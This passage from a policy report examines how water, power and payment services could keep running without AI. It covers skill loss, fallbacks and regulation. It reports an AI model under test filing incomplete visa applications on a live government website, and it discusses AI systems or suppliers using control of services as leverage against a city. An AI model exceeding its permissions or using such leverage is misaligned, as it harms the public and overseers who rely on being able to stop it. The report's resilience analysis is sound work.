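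The threshold comes from the equations, and Park and colleagues say that it is a hypothesis and that nobody has observed it. They fitted the forgetting rate in each of four fields to a single measurement, which almost any forgetting curve could match. For aviation, they treated the 38% of pilots who failed a task as a 38% loss of average skill, although many of those pilots may have only just failed. Their larger test used national maths scores and internet adoption, but other changes in schools could have lowered those scores.

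In the model, doing 20% of the work without AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline, but this raises retained skill only from 0.159 to 0.305, less than a third of full skill. Keeping just over half would require working without AI two days in five. If the model is even roughly right, an annual drill, which takes up one working day in about 250, is too little practice to maintain a crew's skill, though it can test it.

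Recovery is also slow in the model, and how slow depends heavily on α. If a half-skilled crew working entirely by hand gains skill at a rate of a quarter of the full amount per year, α is about 1, and a crew starting from nothing would take 4.6 years to become half-skilled. With α at 0.013, the value Park and colleagues fitted to the maths scores, it would take about 350 years, assuming that value is a yearly rate. They do write of centuries, but nobody has measured α for a water utility. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10, for example by keeping good manuals and experienced trainers, would cut the 4.6 years to 2.3. A utility could also hire people from a neighbour that had kept its skills, unless the neighbours had all bought the same AI system.

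### Costs, weak points and tasks too fast for people

Fallbacks cost money every year and may sit unused for decades. In the earlier example of a 72-hour blackout, a fallback costing $5 million a year would pay for itself if the city needed it about once a century. But the utility would pay for it while residents received most of the benefit, so the utility's managers would have a reason to cut it first. They are less likely to cut a fallback that uses existing equipment. Sweden chose offline approval by chip partly because payment cards already had the technology.

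A fallback can also give an attacker another way in. A standby control system needs its own passwords and updates, and a central vault of bank balances would be an attractive target. A thief might cause an outage to make terminals accept cards offline. The Norwegian security tests found that firms with many separate systems often had weaker security than firms with a few uniform ones. A second AI system would give a remote intruder much more to attack than a hand switch on a pump, which adds almost nothing. These are good reasons to prefer simple fallbacks with tight limits and to keep them disconnected until somebody needs them.

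When a power station fails, fixed-rule controllers and relays steady the grid's frequency, because people have never been fast enough to do it. These devices can keep working without AI. But if an AI system decides when batteries respond to a falling frequency, the batteries' owner should set a fixed local rule that takes over when the system's instructions stop.

Fraud screening is harder to replace. If reviewing a payment takes five minutes, one person can check 96 in an eight-hour day, and a bank would need more than 10,000 people to check a million payments a day. The weaker model in the earlier example flagged 5,895 payments, which about 61 people could review in a day. Without any model, the bank would have to use crude rules, such as low payment limits and a one-day delay on payments to new recipients. Most small payments could still go through, but a family buying a house might have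 to wait.

### What could run without AI today

Running a service without AI is much easier than running it without software. The table gives a judgement for each service, based on how operators use AI in 2026. None of the drills described here tested removing an AI system, and individual operators may depend on AI more than their sector does overall.

| Service | Without AI | Without its normal central software |
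|---|---|---|
| Water | Yes, with somewhat higher pumping costs | Usually, if trained crews can reach the pumps |
| Electricity | Yes, with larger reserves for forecasting errors | In part, using local controllers and crews |
| Mobile and internet | Yes, less efficiently | No, apart from some local connections |
| Shop payments | Yes, with more fraud or lower limits | Essentials for about a week where offline cards work, and cash |
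| Transfers between banks | Yes, with slower checks | Only with an emergency system and recent records |
| New loans | Yes, using scorecards and loan officers | Slowly, on paper |

Water is the service most likely to keep running without the AI system, because its tanks hold a reserve, and shop payments are the least certain. Banks settled card payments long before they used machine learning, but fewer payments were instant then, and criminals didn't have AI. A bank could test what it would lose without its fraud model by using fixed rules instead for a small, random group of customers for a day. It would have to compensate any customers the rules failed to protect.

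## Laws, supervision and industry programmes

A bank that tested itself in this way would mostly do so by choice. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for essential services with hackers, storms and computer failures in mind, and few of those rules mention AI. The rules can still reduce an AI system's leverage if they limit what the system may do, how many operators rely on one supplier, how long it takes to switch to a fallback or how long problems stay hidden.

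### Who may be given authority to act

The EU's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with AI in essential services. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the supplier intends it to be a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can override or stop it. Operators will have to assign trained people to supervise it. Suppliers of infrastructure systems will check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

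These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Annex III includes infrastructure, so the earlier date applies to a program that manages a town's water supply.

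The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also clarified what a safety component is. AI used only for purposes such as efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules a town's pumps to save electricity would therefore be high-risk if its failure could leave a hospital without water. If crews could take over within an hour, the supplier could fairly argue that a failure of the agent would endanger nobody. But the supplier makes that judgement when it sells the system, and the crews may later lose their skills. A failure would then be dangerous, and it is unclear who would have to reclassify the system.

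An explanatory passage in the original Act adds to the doubt by describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. Read literally, that would exclude the program that runs the pumps. But courts give such passages less weight than the articles, and the new wording about failure suggests that the program is included.

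Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs an AI system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside the high-risk rules.

American grid standards restrict an AI system's authority less directly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes them, and they become mandatory once a federal regulator approves them. Utilities must staff certain real-time positions in high-voltage control rooms with certified operators, so an AI system can't take over those positions. But a certified operator may accept every recommendation the system makes.

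The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers more sectors and includes much more about AI, including where utilities should require human approval, but it is voluntary. A utility could make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract, but a small town buying from a large AI company may lack the bargaining power to do so.

### How concentrated suppliers are

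The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important function, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on a single company. European supervisors use the registers to designate critical suppliers, based partly on how many important firms rely on a supplier and how easily those firms could replace it.

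The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, as well as data-centre, telecoms and consulting companies. It doesn't include any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop models, and supervisors can examine the ones that banks use through the two companies' cloud services.

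Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If it withholds information or refuses an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover every day for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, that is about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months. They can't impose this fine on a supplier that cooperates with the inspection but rejects the recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service. If that would also stop the banks' payments, the authorities would be in the same position as the city that suspected its grid system, and the supplier would have little reason to expect the order.

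Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties in finance. The regulators' rules took effect on January 1, 2025 and require suppliers to test their resilience, map their own dependencies and report incidents. The rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and it had designated none by January 2026, when Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

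The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend supervision of suppliers to other British services. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that regulators could designate a supplier as critical if disruption to it would probably significantly affect the economy or daily life. The Bill would also cover many companies that manage other firms' IT, data centres of at least one megawatt (ten megawatts if they serve only their owner), and organisations that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of consumer appliances. A company would reach that last threshold by controlling about 43,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each.

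This last category covers companies that control electricity demand from devices such as chargers, heat pumps and batteries, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Solar panels supply electricity, so the inverter manufacturer in the earlier example might not be covered unless a regulator designated it a critical supplier.

By the autumn, the Bill was nearly through Parliament and had reached Report Stage in the House of Lords, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It was not yet law on October 19, when the government proposed another amendment, on AI-related incidents. Later regulations will have to fill in much of the detail.

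None of these laws limits how much of a market one supplier may serve. In August the British government also suggested banning essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). This would reduce the danger from a hostile supplier, but with only three or four suitable AI suppliers, every ban would leave operators more dependent on the rest.

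### How long a fallback takes

American grid standards require operators of the high-voltage network to be able to move from their main control centre to backup arrangements within two hours. Every year they must measure how long the move takes and then run the backup for at least two hours. In the earlier example of a city that loses $10 million an hour, restoring full service in two hours would limit the loss to $20 million. The threatener's own loss would be $100 million, so the threat would be worth nothing.

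However, the standard covers the loss of a control centre, not the loss of an AI system. If both centres use the same supplier's model, a utility could pass the annual test and still lose both centres when the supplier withdraws the model. The standard already forbids the main and backup arrangements from depending on each other for essential functions. Regulators could clarify that this covers shared AI models, which would probably be quicker than passing a new law.

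The standards don't apply to most local distribution networks or to water. American water systems serving more than 3,300 people must review their risks and emergency plans every five years, but no federal rule requires them to practise running without their control software. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction later that year after several states and water industry groups challenged it in court.

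The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, water, telecoms and 15 other sectors, but usually only medium-sized and large organisations. They must have backups and disaster recovery plans, but the directive sets no fixed time limit for recovery. Member states had until October 2024 to put it into national law, and many were late.

Financial rules are more demanding. Under DORA, firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. Since March 2025, British firms have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within a maximum they set themselves, even in a severe but plausible scenario. A bank might decide that customers can manage without transfers for a day. The bank also chooses most of the scenarios, so it tests for the loss of its AI supplier only if it or its supervisor thinks to include it.

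The AI Act's stop function doesn't fill this gap, because a utility that stops an agent still needs someone to run the pumps. The Act mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a high-risk system robust.

Montana came closer to requiring a fallback for AI itself. As introduced, the state's Right to Compute Act would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required a yearly test of their plan for operating without the AI. Legislators removed both requirements before the governor signed the Act in 2025. The final text requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this. The law does not require a shutdown mechanism, although some descriptions say it does.

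### How soon trouble is reported

Reporting deadlines are much more common than deadlines for restoring service. The table shows how soon a first report is due under the main rules.

| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | In force |
| NIS2 | Operators in 18 sectors | 24 hours | In force where countries have adopted it |
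| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | 24 hours | In force since September 11, 2026 |
| AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk AI | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | From December 2027 for infrastructure |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators and important suppliers | 24 hours | Still before Parliament in October |
| US grid standards | High-voltage grid operators | 1 hour after identifying a reportable cyberattack | In force |

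All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the problem, and some start only once the operator has classified it. If an AI system delays one company's payments for three weeks before anybody notices, the bank can meet a 24-hour reporting deadline, but its report will still come more than three weeks after the delays began. The AI Act's two-day limit also might not apply to a blackout that engineers fully repair within a day, because the disruption wouldn't be irreversible. Deaths, serious injuries or major property damage would still have to be reported, but under longer deadlines.

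The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers outside the EU that sell there, but it generally excludes stand-alone cloud services, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A pump controller would usually be covered, while an AI agent that sends it instructions from a supplier's data centre might not be. The Act's full security requirements start in December 2027. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that a company may have to report the same incident under this Act, NIS2 and DORA. The European Commission has proposed a single website for reporting under all three, which would save staff time during an incident.

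The United States has no general reporting deadline for AI developers. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make infrastructure operators report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but it left the details to a rule from CISA, which missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it.

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website between May and August. The disclosure came about five months after the first application. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process.

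An agent that exceeds its permissions without stopping a service may not trigger any of the deadlines in the table. Britain is considering how to include such near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The October amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related incidents happen, and later regulations will set the details (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Reports of near misses may be the most useful kind here, since nobody has yet recorded an AI system using control of a public service as leverage.

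### Voluntary programmes and the case for duties

The main American programmes are voluntary. Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on July 14, 2026, collects reports of software flaws, including the many that AI models now find. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon work with companies to remove duplicates, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered such promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations set priorities.

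Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, and at launch the government hadn't said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The initiative should make it harder for intruders to take over a utility's software, but it doesn't address dependence on software that has no flaws.

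JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, is expanding the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group his bank founded with Mastercard, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others. He and the Alliance have approached more than 40 companies in finance, energy, water, telecoms and transport, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. Reuters' sources didn't say how many had agreed to join. The group wants to share information about how its members use AI and what could go wrong, and it hopes to be fully working by the end of 2026.

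An alliance like this could also bargain jointly with AI suppliers, as Emerson's theory suggests, though competition law might restrict what its members could agree on. Dimon's stated aims don't include joint bargaining. Small water utilities, which have the least bargaining power, would gain only if they were members or if suppliers gave everyone the same terms.

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that companies share more when they don't fear punishment. On November 12, Trump's AI task force discussed how infrastructure operators could report flaws and attacks without legal consequences, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials had also urged government agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي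 على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the same task force had warned developers a month earlier that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

Reuters reported no decisions from the November meeting, and the government's statement didn't make clear whether reporting would be compulsory (Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026)). A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will have one more reason not to share that information.

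Critics doubt that AI companies will report incidents voluntarily. In 2026, several companies disclosed incidents weeks or months late, some only after outside researchers had found them. Suppose a company thinks an unreported incident has a one in five chance of becoming public. If reporting it would cost $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and exposure would cost $30 million, staying silent is cheaper, at an average of $6 million. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting to $5 million would make reporting the cheaper choice. So would a fine that raised the cost of exposure to $60 million, because silence would then cost $12 million on average.

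Compulsory reporting can work alongside legal protection for those who report, as it has in American aviation since the 1970s. Airlines and other aircraft operators must report accidents immediately, while a pilot who makes an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to a confidential programme within ten days. A version for AI could require companies to report outages and unauthorised actions, but protect those that promptly disclose near misses. A company that concealed an incident would lose the protection.

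One weakness of legal duties is that a company might do only the minimum they require. NIS2 can require a water utility to write a recovery plan, but the utility could comply with a plan that its night shift is unable to carry out. Outside tests would help, but they cost money, and regulators need skilled staff to judge the results.

### Operators or AI developers

Most of the binding rules apply to operators. That makes sense for rules about time to fallback, because a utility knows which pumps its AI system controls and how long a fallback takes. But operators often know little about the model itself, as the British survey of financial firms showed. The developer knows the model better but may not know which towns depend on it.

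The EU has tried to divide responsibility between AI developers and the contractors that adapt their systems. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators, wherever their customers use the models. A contractor that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one for a water utility becomes legally responsible for it as its provider. The original developer must then give the contractor technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing.

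Under the amended Act, a developer can avoid that duty to cooperate by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a developer that never intended its chatbot to run pumps. But if a contractor ignores the restriction, the utility could come to depend on a system whose developer has no duty to help under that article.

The US executive order that created Gold Eagle provides for a voluntary government review of AI models before release and rules out compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American open-weight models would be exempt. An operator can run an open-weight model on its own machines even if the developer withdraws support, so such a model can reduce a supplier's leverage. But under this plan, the government might never have tested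 it for dangerous abilities.

The White House has intervened in the distribution of AI models even though review is voluntary. It temporarily restricted exports of an Anthropic model and asked OpenAI to limit another release, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Many in the industry responded by asking for more consistent regulation. A utility planning a ten-year contract would also benefit from predictable rules, because a sudden government order or a supplier's decision could end its access to a model.

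### Security and speed

The EU delayed its high-risk rules because technical standards were late and compliance was harder than expected, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Enforcing the rules before suppliers knew how to meet them might have produced paperwork without much safety. But operators keep buying AI during the delay. If the number of installed systems grows by 50% a year, it will rise by about 72% in the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027. Many of those systems would qualify for the exemption for products already on the market.

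In the United States, the executive order also directs agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain AI security tools, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). There is a good case for this, because attackers are using AI to find flaws faster and small utilities can't hire enough specialists to keep up. But small utilities also have the fewest staff to take over the tool's work if it fails or its supplier raises the price. For a modest extra cost, the government could use the same programme to fund an annual drill in which staff work without the tool.

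The task force may still propose stronger measures. It has commissioned a report on AI risks that covers infrastructure protection and control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its 120-day term ends in February 2027. At a Washington conference in December, speakers called for more cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure operators (Keith (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*).

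### Systems too useful to remove

Most of these measures take effect when something has gone wrong or looks likely to. None is aimed at an AI system that works well but has become too hard to remove. If a system has run a town's pumps faultlessly for ten years while the crews who used to run them retired, the utility has no incident to report or flaw to fix.

DORA comes closest, by requiring a bank to have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important function without disrupting its business or harming its customers. But the plan can be to move to another AI supplier, and the rule doesn't cover models the bank builds and runs itself. Suppose 100 banks are split evenly between two suppliers, and each bank plans to switch to the other. Each plan may look sound on its own, but if one supplier fails, the other must take on 50 banks at once.

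Montana's abandoned annual test would have dealt with the problem more directly. The test would have been much more expensive for a utility that had given up its hand switches and trained crews than for one that still had them, so utilities would have had a reason to keep both.

Governments have forced companies to remove working technology. In 2020 Britain ordered telecoms companies to take Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks by the end of 2027 because of security concerns. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help smaller companies replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, then added about $3 billion in 2024 because the first sum was too small. In both countries the old equipment could keep running while engineers installed replacements from companies such as Ericsson and Nokia. A city that suspected its AI system of being dangerous might have only hours to remove it, which is too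 little time to hire a trained crew.
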